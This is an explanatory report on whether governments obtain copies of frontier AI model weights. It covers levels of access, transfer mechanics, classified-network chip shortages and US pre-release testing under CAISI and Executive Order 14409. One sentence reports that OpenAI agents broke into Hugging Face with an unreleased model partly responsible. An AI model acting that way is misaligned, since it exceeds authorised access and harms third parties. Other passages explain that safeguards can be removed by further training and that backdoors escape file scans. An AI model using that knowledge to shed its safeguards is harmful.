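# Do governments receive copies of frontier AI models right after training?

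## What it means for a government to have a model's weights

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they mostly sell the use of a model while keeping the model itself on computers they control. Governments buy that use like other customers. They also test new models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies want the best models early. In public discussion, people often confuse using a model with having the model itself, as a file that can be run without the company. Whether any government receives that file, and whether it does so as soon as training ends, is a separate question.

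The file in question holds the model's weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its report on openly published models, defines weights as the numerical values that a model has learned during training. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. At the far end comes a probability for every possible next token:

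$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t; \theta)$

Here the $x$'s are tokens and $\theta$ stands for all the weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training is the long process of adjusting $\theta$, which stays fixed once training ends.

Anyone with $\theta$, a description of the layers and enough suitable processors can run the same model without the company that trained it. NTIA described the consequences of a developer publishing weights openly, and most of them also apply when only one recipient has a copy. The recipient can run the model on its own machines without sharing any data with the developer. It can also train the model further, including to remove safeguards. The developer cannot take the file back or see what the recipient does with it.

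### What a copy lacks

A copy of the weights alone is much less than the product customers use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a component from the ability to use it, which also takes hardware, hosting and technical skill. Running a model also involves serving software, which spreads the model over many processors and formats each request. The software also applies settings, such as how much randomness to allow in choosing the next token, and badly chosen settings can make a good model look poor.

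In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, then reproduced one of DeepSeek's benchmark scores to rule out configuration errors. An agency with the weights of an unpublished model would need similar guidance from the company, or would have to find working settings by trial and error.

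A government's copy of a model also stays the same until it is replaced. Good public evidence of this comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its Claude models, and Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that Claude models on the department's systems are static. Anthropic cannot update one the way a software company updates a program; it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Solaiman and colleagues consider this stability a benefit of local hosting, because the user keeps the same version with no outside dependency, whereas a model behind a company's interface can change without notice. The drawback for an agency is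 that its copy of a leading model soon falls behind newer models.

A copy of a model's weights includes the refusals it learned in training, but not the filters that scan requests and answers, which are separate programs. The court described commercial Claude as having both, plus a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy still applies to Claude Gov, but only as a contract term, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. An agency that wants a model's full abilities may well prefer it without the filters.

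A government that obtained a model's weights without the company's consent would not get help from the engineers who know the model. Anthropic offered such help when the Department of War moved to drop Claude, saying it would keep supplying its models during the changeover "with continuing support from our engineers".

### Five levels of access

Government access to a model comes in degrees, which differ in how much the company has to let go of.

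1. *Queries through the company's service.* The agency sends prompts and gets answers, much as a business customer does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers this way, through an enterprise service with federal security authorisation, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.
2. *Queries to a version with reduced safeguards.* The weights stay where they are, but the company switches off filters or offers a variant without the usual refusals. CAISI planned to study models in this condition under its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).
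3. *Inspection of the model's internals on the company's machines.* A government scientist might, for instance, record the activations (the intermediate numbers a model produces as it works) while the model answers questions about weapons, through an interface that never lets the file out.
4. *A copy on a government network that the developer or a contractor runs.* Claude Gov reached the Department of War through Anthropic's partner platforms, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on a supercomputer on its classified network.
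5. *A copy the agency itself can duplicate and run.* CAISI had this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it served from cloud processors.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters more than it may seem to, because a general-purpose safeguard can fail to distinguish a public health agency from a stranger asking about pathogens. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners had to resolve the problem.

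Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off computing environments, on Google's cloud. OpenMined, which built the software for the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the institute could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the institute's prompts or the model's responses. The arrangement came close to level 3, but the test used only prompts and responses, so in substance it was level 1 access with unusually good privacy. It still shows that an evaluator's code can run next to a model's weights without the evaluator getting them. CAISI has taken up the same line of work, according to its *Announcement* of a research agreement with OpenMined.

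Researchers who study model testing usually speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they use "white-box" in different ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for full access to activations, training signals and further training, and notes that a company can grant this through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. That is level 3. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same word for possession of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses a separate term, "de facto white-box", for running arbitrary processes on a model without copying it. An agency with "white-box access" therefore may or may not have a copy of the weights.

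Custody is the practical power to copy, run or withhold the weights file without the developer's cooperation, and it distinguishes holding a model's weights from only using the model. An agency has custody at level 5 and above. At levels 1 to 3, the company can end the arrangement by closing an account.

At Level 4, a developer can lose control of a copy without the agency fully gaining it. The court found that once a Claude model is running on the Department of War's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. But Anthropic provides the model either to the department or to a primary defence contractor, and where a contractor administers the machines, its staff may be the ones who can copy the file. The court's account of the facts does not establish whether the department's own staff could copy a Claude model onto a second network.

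### Why "access" in the news settles little

Journalists can rarely establish which of these levels they are describing. An official of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and the defence of classified networks, said it wanted access to every model. Defense One pointed out that this could mean a company-controlled service, a version inside a government environment or access for security testing. Nextgov reported that CAISI's tests would take place "in classified environments", which might mean a copy on a government network or only cleared staff at a secure terminal. In April 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had kept from general release. Axios could not say how the NSA was using it.

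Better evidence came in June, when the US administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models and the company pulled back their release. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, as Defense One reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). If analysts lose a model when its maker withdraws it, they probably never had their own copy of the weights, though they could have had a copy and lost permission to use it.

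An official told The Economist's defence editor that NSA red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos because their authority to do so came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. An agency can lose that kind of authority and still have the model's files on its disks. One of Defense One's two anonymous sources also said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements, which could mean installed copies or accounts that the controls did not cover.

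### From training to release

Training has no single end. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words from an enormous collection of text, which produces a raw model that is knowledgeable but hard to direct. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions, carry out tasks and decline some requests. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout. The developer's staff then use the model themselves, which is called internal deployment, often before the public knows it exists. Outside bodies may do pre-release testing during the same weeks. Some models then go to chosen partners in a limited release, and most eventually reach general release.

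Mythos is a rare case in which the public record shows when a government became involved with a model. According to the facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies while the model was still deployed only inside the company. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, and it gave government partners access some time after the briefings. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute, but neither side had any reason to describe a secret arrangement in a public filing.

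"Right after training" more naturally means the end of post-training. This is also the more important meaning, because the weights are then close to their final form, and a government with a copy would have what the developer's own staff have before anyone else does. Read strictly, the phrase could also mean the end of pretraining. A raw model would have few trained-in refusals and would suit an agency with a team able to do its own post-training. People also use the phrase loosely for any time before general release. It is much easier to answer "yes" in that sense, because it includes testing programmes. The voluntary US scheme of June 2026 allows the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get a model, but such access need not involve a copy of the weights.

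An early copy may also differ from the model released to the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change enough in that time to make the tested version a poor guide to the released one.

### Four questions in one

A yes or no answer about whether governments receive early copies would be misleading because it would combine four questions that can have different answers: whether any agency has a model's weights, which models' weights it has, how soon after training it received them, and who decided it should have them.

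Once a model's weights are published, anyone can have a copy, including a government. This is why CAISI could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro. The uncertainty is about closed-weight models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface or similar means. An open-weight model is also in this group until its weights are published. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and NIST lists the publication of its weights as a separate event.

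Which model an agency holds matters as much as whether it holds one, because the copy could be of the newest model, an older one or a special edition. Claude Gov consists of dedicated models for national security users, so a copy on a military network may not be the model that Anthropic's staff were using the week training finished. Timing also matters, because a copy of a model already on public sale gives an agency independence from the company but not early access.

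A company can supply a model's weights under contract, a government might compel the company to hand them over, or an agency might take them without the company's knowledge. These routes differ in how reliably they would deliver later models, since a company that supplies one model under contract can decline to supply the next. Disputes over obtaining the weights are also easy to confuse with disputes over how a government may use a model it already has. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the name of national defence, to make it provide its services without restrictions. His department already had Claude on its systems, and the dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

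## What it takes to move, store and run a copy

If a developer agreed to give an agency a copy of a new model on the day post-training ended, most of the work would be ordinary file handling, which a small team could finish in a day or two. The main expense would be getting enough suitable computers to run the model.

### A transfer, step by step

The developer's engineers start by choosing one of the checkpoints they saved during training. These files are bigger than most recipients need because they hold both the model's weights and running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. In a common set-up, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A copy for everyday use needs only the weights. Engineers often quantise these, which means storing each number less precisely, and this usually lowers quality slightly. An agency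 that planned to train the model further would want the high-precision version, but the compressed file would be better for one that only wanted answers.

The engineers then encrypt the file with a secret key, which hardly changes its size. They send the key separately, so a thief who steals the drive in transit can't use the model. Some recent accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, can decrypt a model inside protected memory that the machine's owner cannot read, and a developer can release the key only to hardware set up this way. A government data centre could then store the file for years without its staff having a usable copy. If the agency gets the key itself, it has level 5 access.

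Moving the file between two ordinary data centres takes a fast link and some time. If both parties rent from the same cloud company, the file may only have to move between that company's machines. Classified networks are harder because they never connect to the public internet. A cleared employee has to carry in a drive, or staff send the file through a one-way link, which is hardware that physically passes data in only one direction. Staff also scan incoming files for malware. Scanning matters for some older formats for model weights, because opening such a file can run hidden code, while newer formats hold only numbers and labels. A scan reveals very little about the numbers themselves, so it would miss a back door that came from training.

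Before sending the file, the developer computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. The agency computes the hash again when the file arrives, and if the two match, the file is intact. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different number. Hashing a terabyte read at 2 gigabytes per second takes about eight minutes.

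A matching hash shows that the agency has the file the developer sent, which may not be the developer's newest model. To check, the agency would have to compare its copy's answers with those from the developer's own service. A quantised copy of a model also has a different hash from the original.

Staff then load the weights into the accelerators' memory, which takes minutes. They also set up the serving software, which can take far longer without the developer's advice.

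Someone should record who handles the copy at every stage. A custody log for a drive lists its serial number and everyone who signed for it, and a server's access logs list the accounts that opened or copied the file. The records matter because copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so nobody can tell from the file how many other copies exist. But whoever operates the machines also keeps the logs, so on a network that the agency runs, the developer would probably learn of a second copy only if the agency disclosed it.

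### File size and transfer time

The size of a weights file in bytes is

$S = \dfrac{N \times b}{8}$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bits that store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each therefore takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a drive that costs a few hundred dollars at most.

The transfer time is $8S/r$, where $r$ is the speed of the link in bits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, 1 terabyte takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, closer to a home connection, it takes about 22 hours. Developers can cap outgoing data to slow theft, but a developer that wants to send the file can lift the cap.

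To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the accelerators' memory. The minimum number of accelerators is the file size divided by the memory of each one, rounded up. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes. In the next generation, each Blackwell processor in a Grace Blackwell system has about 186 gigabytes. The trillion-parameter model therefore needs at least 13 H100s or six of these Blackwell processors.

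Closed developers rarely publish parameter counts, but DeepSeek does. Its V4 Pro, which CAISI ran itself in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes, but DeepSeek stores most of them at 4 bits, so the published files total roughly 865 gigabytes.

| Copy | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Minimum H100s | Minimum Blackwell processors |
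|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 13 | 6 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 25 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro as published | about 0.87 TB | 12 minutes | 19 hours | 11 | 5 |
| 1 trillion parameters, full training checkpoint | about 12 TB | 2 hours 40 minutes | 11 days | – | – |

Real transfers are slower, because links rarely run at full speed and encrypting, scanning and hashing each require reading the whole file again. The leading closed models may also be much larger than DeepSeek's. But even a model with ten trillion parameters at 8 bits would take only a little over two hours to send over the faster link, so file size is no obstacle to handing over a copy right after training.

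Running the model for many people takes more hardware than the minimum counts, which leave room only for the weights. The model also has to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress. A design with 80 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token at 2 bytes per number, needs about 0.33 megabytes per token. A document of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore takes up 33 gigabytes. A hundred analysts with one such document each would need 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the trillion-parameter model. Newer designs, including DeepSeek's, store much less per token, but each additional user still requires more memory and processing, whereas the agency only has to copy the weights once.

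### Too few chips on classified networks

In 2026, US spy agencies had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips on their classified networks, according to current and former officials. The newest versions of ChatGPT required those chips, so the CIA, the NSA and others on the classified cloud could not test or use those models there. The main public account is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May.

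The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly for infrastructure that could support the chips, but Congress still had to agree. Meanwhile, the administration was redirecting $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. The officials were anonymous. The White House declined to discuss the shortage, and its spokesman attacked "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not specifically deny that chips were short.

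Grace Blackwell systems need a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, so an agency cannot simply install them in an old machine room. The agencies mostly run their classified models on networks operated by Amazon Web Services (AWS), in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones and have stricter security. Companies cannot quickly convert a commercial site to classified work. The agencies would face a significant delay even if they had the money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer article. They could run some work on unclassified networks instead, but that would risk exposing secrets.

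By the arithmetic above, enough older chips can hold a very large model, so it is not obvious why an OpenAI model would *require* Grace Blackwell. One possible reason is that Blackwell chips calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, while the previous generation has to convert them first. Another is that Nvidia links 72 Blackwell processors so closely that they can work almost as one machine, and OpenAI may have built its serving software around that. "Require" may therefore mean that the model could run on other hardware, but too slowly or at too high a cost.

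Anthropic's Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation, and the White House let the NSA keep using it partly to get around the shortage. So the lack of Grace Blackwell chips is evidence about OpenAI's newest models on classified networks in the spring of 2026, but has little bearing on Anthropic's. Even with enough new chips, the NSA would have needed a separate agreement to use OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

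### Storing a copy for later

An agency might take the weights anyway and wait for the chips. Storage costs next to nothing, and a stored copy would protect against losing a model the way some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5 in June. The agency might not even have to wait. If the model can run on older chips, a few dozen would be enough for a small team to use it slowly, and the NSA could very likely find that many. A chip shortage is therefore evidence against thousands of analysts using a model, but much weaker evidence against a copy existing.

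There is some evidence against a stored copy, however. The officials said that the shortage had kept agencies from testing the newest ChatGPT versions as well as from using them widely. A small team could test a stored copy on a few spare accelerators, so if the NSA or the CIA had held OpenAI's newest weights in May, their specialists would probably have tried them, unless the software could not run on older hardware. The officials might also not have known about a closely held copy, or might have kept quiet about one.

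A stored model also loses value as newer ones come out. Federal customers had GPT-5.6 by August, according to Defense One, so an agency that had stored an earlier OpenAI model in May could by then get better answers from an ordinary account, at least for unclassified work. For the developer, each stored copy is another place somebody could steal the model from, and it serves no users. Keeping copies in reserve is technically easy, but it makes sense mainly as insurance, and no public source shows that an agency has done it with a closed model.

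### What became of the $9 billion

On 24 June 2026, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in extra spending, much of it connected with the war in Iran. The request included $12.1 billion for classified programmes, with no explanation of what they were, according to Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026), which drew on the document itself.

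*War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), a line-by-line analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found no public line for spy-agency chips. CSIS assumed that about $1 billion of the $12.1 billion was for the war and the rest was for classified purchases and other intelligence work. The $9 billion could fit inside the $12.1 billion line, and the other classified items in the request are far too small to hold it. But the match in size is the only public reason to connect the two, and the administration could equally have put the chips in the regular intelligence budget.

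Congress has not cleared the matter up. On 22 July the House voted 216 to 214 to adopt a $95 billion Republican budget plan for the war and other White House priorities, which ABC7 Los Angeles' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026) describes as a long-shot effort. Such a plan sets the terms for later legislation but releases no money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a separate bill that would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The summary highlights munitions, missile defence, drones and ships. Congress puts the details of most intelligence spending in classified annexes, so it could approve money for the chips without listing them publicly.

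Companies have meanwhile announced capacity of their own. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported that AWS offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits at the end of June. Credits make computing cheaper for the agencies but add no capacity. A month later the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would put CoreWeave's AI platform inside accredited facilities for classified intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, considers clearance, rather than chips, the real constraint. This fits the officials' account, since an analyst on a classified network cannot use a chip in a commercial data centre.

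The largest announcement came in August, when AWS and Nvidia said they plan to build "AI factories" with 100,000 accelerators for the federal government (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). Six Blackwell processors can hold a trillion-parameter model, so even a small share of those accelerators would be enough hardware to run new models on classified networks, if they were installed in buildings cleared for secret work.

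## US government testing before release

Safety testing is the most obvious way for a new model's weights to reach a US agency, because the government tests some models before release and testers might want a copy. The practice dates from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed the office CAISI in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

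Under the 2024 terms, the office was to receive "access to major new models" from each company before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The terms did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. All five participate voluntarily, and as of that month Congress had not written CAISI into law, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

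### What CAISI's testers receive

NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the most useful official account of the tests. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some were of leading models that were still unreleased, though the total may also include tests of models already on sale. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part, so a company that shows a model to CAISI may be showing it to several agencies.

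CAISI therefore has level 2 access at least some of the time, meaning it can query a version with reduced safeguards. The announcement does not establish any higher level of access. It does not mention weights, and its statement that developers "provide CAISI with models" could mean either that they send a file or that they open an account with the filters switched off. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* says the companies agreed to "hand over" new models, which sounds more like sending a file, but this is a journalist's paraphrase of the same announcement.

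Some indirect evidence suggests that the companies usually keep the weights. If CAISI routinely received weights, it would have less need for developers to reduce the safeguards, since the weights don't include the filters and testers could train away many of the refusals themselves. CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software lets an evaluator test a model without obtaining it. CAISI would have less reason to pursue this if it already had the weights. Neither point is conclusive. A company could send the weights of a variant trained without refusals, and CAISI might want OpenMined's software anyway because it also hides the tester's questions from the company.

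A plain statement from CAISI or a developer would be much better evidence. The natural place for one is a system card, the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. One sentence saying where the government's testers ran the model would settle the question for that model.

It is also uncertain where the tests take place. Nextgov reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments, but the official wording is only that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which could be true even if no classified testing takes place. Because of the chip shortage, testing OpenAI's newest models on the spy agencies' classified cloud was probably still only a plan in May.

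Official information about the tests then became scarcer. The Commerce Department's copy of the announcement disappeared from its website on 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), although NIST has the same text on its site. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd sent two White House officials a letter about these reports, which his office published (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Outsiders learned from one of CAISI's public reports that it had run its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If CAISI ever held a copy of an American company's model, its reports would be one of the few places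 where the public might find out.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. It shifted government testing from the Commerce Department towards the NSA. The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing in less than two pages.

The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified measure of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models cross that threshold and so count as covered frontier models. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under that framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30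 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The order does not contain the word "weights", or anything about copying, storing, returning or deleting a model. Whether the government would receive a copy therefore depends on what "access" means. Earlier in the order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Access must mean use in that passage, since nobody proposes to give rural hospitals the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking. It would be a little strange for the same word to mean delivery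 of a file two pages later.

The conditions on the government's access cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. They are some evidence that the government would receive a copy of the weights, because a developer would demand rules on cybersecurity and insider risk if its weights were going to be stored on government machines. But a developer might well demand the same rules for an account, because a careless or dishonest official could do damage with a powerful hacking model without having the weights. The drafters allowed for a copy but did not require one.

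The 30-day period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came out before the framework existed, but their timeline illustrates the difference. OpenAI began a limited preview for selected partners on 26 June, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Thirty days before the preview was 27 May, so a government that had used the full period would have had the models six weeks before that clearance.

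The government may have received much less in that case. OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before the launch, which could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of hands-on testing. OpenAI also limited the first release at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites this episode and the June export controls on Anthropic's models as evidence that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The argument is fairly persuasive about release dates, because a company that has watched a rival lose its product for more than two weeks will think hard before refusing a request. But the known pressure on OpenAI concerned who could use GPT-5.6 and when, and there is no public sign that officials asked for the weights.

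Developers can also stay out of a voluntary scheme or leave it. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly declined to give Britain's testers new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In the US, the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, so if testing did involve copies of the weights, the proposal could mean that more places hold them.

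### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was not classified, but an official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through the document with a small group of companies. Only companies in the process would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

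The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed on the August meetings and then spoke to journalists.

Axios reported, citing these people, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. During the 30 days, the models "would be stored in high-security environments", with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

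Those few words are the best public evidence that the government might receive model weights during pre-release testing, but they don't specify whose environments or whose employees are involved.

If the environments are the government's, the company would send the weights to a secure network, the logs would record which officials used them, and the restricted employees would be government staff. This would be level 4 or level 5 access. The word "stored" fits this reading well, since people don't normally say a model is "stored" when it has stayed where it was. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also wrote that developers can "hand such a model to the government", though this may be no more precise than other journalists' use of "access".

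The environments could instead belong to the company. The developer would lock the model down on its own servers and keep most of its staff away from it, while officials logged in from outside, so the government would not receive a copy. Nolan read the line about employees this way, as a limit on a company's use of its own unreleased model. Such a rule would have been relevant at the time, because OpenAI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible. But it would burden the companies, which use their newest models to write code and do research, and they were free to refuse.

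The two ambiguities are also independent. Officials could hold a copy on a government network while the company restricted its own staff too, or they could log in to the company's servers under rules that limited only officials.

The executive order makes it somewhat more likely that the employees work for the government. Its insider-risk requirement applies to the government's access, and an agency would normally meet such a requirement by limiting who can use a model and keeping logs. This doesn't establish where the model is stored, because an agency can also restrict and log its staff's use of an account on someone else's server. The word "stored" comes from a reporter's paraphrase of people who described a meeting about a document. It is reason to take the possibility of government copies seriously, but it is weak evidence that they exist.

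Axios reported that officials at the meeting encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, instead of early-stage ones. This reduces the risk of testing a version that differs from the released one. But even if the framework does involve copies, the government was asking for them near release, not right after training.

Open-weight models are outside the framework altogether, so it gives the government no early look at them before their weights are published.

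### What the NSA's deputy director said

On 27 August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He said that many conversations were under way with industry, especially the frontier companies. According to Defense One, he did not name the companies or the models the NSA was using, or say whether any developer had given the agency access to an unreleased system. He also did not make clear whether the voluntary programme was fully running.

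The remark suggests that the NSA did not yet have access to all the models, even through an account. An agency that received every new model as training ended would have little reason to say publicly that it wanted access, unless it was hiding the arrangement. The remark is therefore modest evidence that the leading companies were not all routinely supplying the agency with weights. It is not evidence for or against a private arrangement with one of them.

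It is also unclear whether Kosiba was talking about testing models or using them, since the NSA does both. By August it was using versions of Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June, also calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. A tester needs a model for only a few weeks, but an agency that wants to use it against foreign networks would prefer to keep it. Because the NSA has both roles, access granted for testing could become long-term, and the order's mention of "use" requirements may be an attempt to prevent this. Representative Lori Trahan has argued instead for putting oversight of frontier AI in a civilian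 agency.

### Models that only the company's staff can use

Pre-release testing is a poor way for the government to see a newly trained model, because the developer decides when the release process starts. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the Trump administration, uses the term "undisclosed model" for a model that has finished training but is known only to the company's staff. Staff typically spend weeks preparing such a model for customers, while their colleagues already use it for research and programming.

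The institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in capability. It doesn't explain how it reached this estimate, and a two-month lead in capability is not quite the same as a two-month wait between training and release. Still, the estimate gives a rough idea of what a 30-day window misses. If a company used a new model internally for two months before giving it to trusted partners, the government would have access only during the second month. Some waits are longer, such as the four months between OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 and its release. A window that opened 30 days before release would have missed the first three of those months.

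The 30-day period never starts for a model that a company doesn't intend to release. It also doesn't start for anything built by Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as long as the company releases no models. The institute also mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026, the same month the government restricted exports of Mythos 5. Those restrictions apparently did not cover the successor.

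The government learns about undisclosed models when a company chooses to tell it. CAISI had tested unreleased models by May, and Anthropic briefed senior officials about Mythos while only Anthropic's staff could use it. The institute therefore goes too far when it describes undisclosed models as entirely unknown to the government.

One clause in the order could allow earlier government access. It lets developers engage with the government on whether models "under development" are covered, but the institute says it is unclear whether this involves access or testing, or at what stage. A developer might only send benchmark scores. The institute first proposes interpreting the clause as giving agencies access as soon as a model equals or surpasses the company's best internal model. Second, it proposes that the president make such access compulsory. Third, it proposes a regular report, perhaps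 monthly, on the abilities of each company's undisclosed models.

The first two proposals come close to access right after training, but even they do not specify a copy of the weights. A think tank friendly to the administration was asking for such early access in the summer of 2026, which suggests that it was not routine, though the think tank's analysts might not have known about a secret arrangement. The August framework's preference for models near release also suggests this.

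### Sending the model out or bringing testers in

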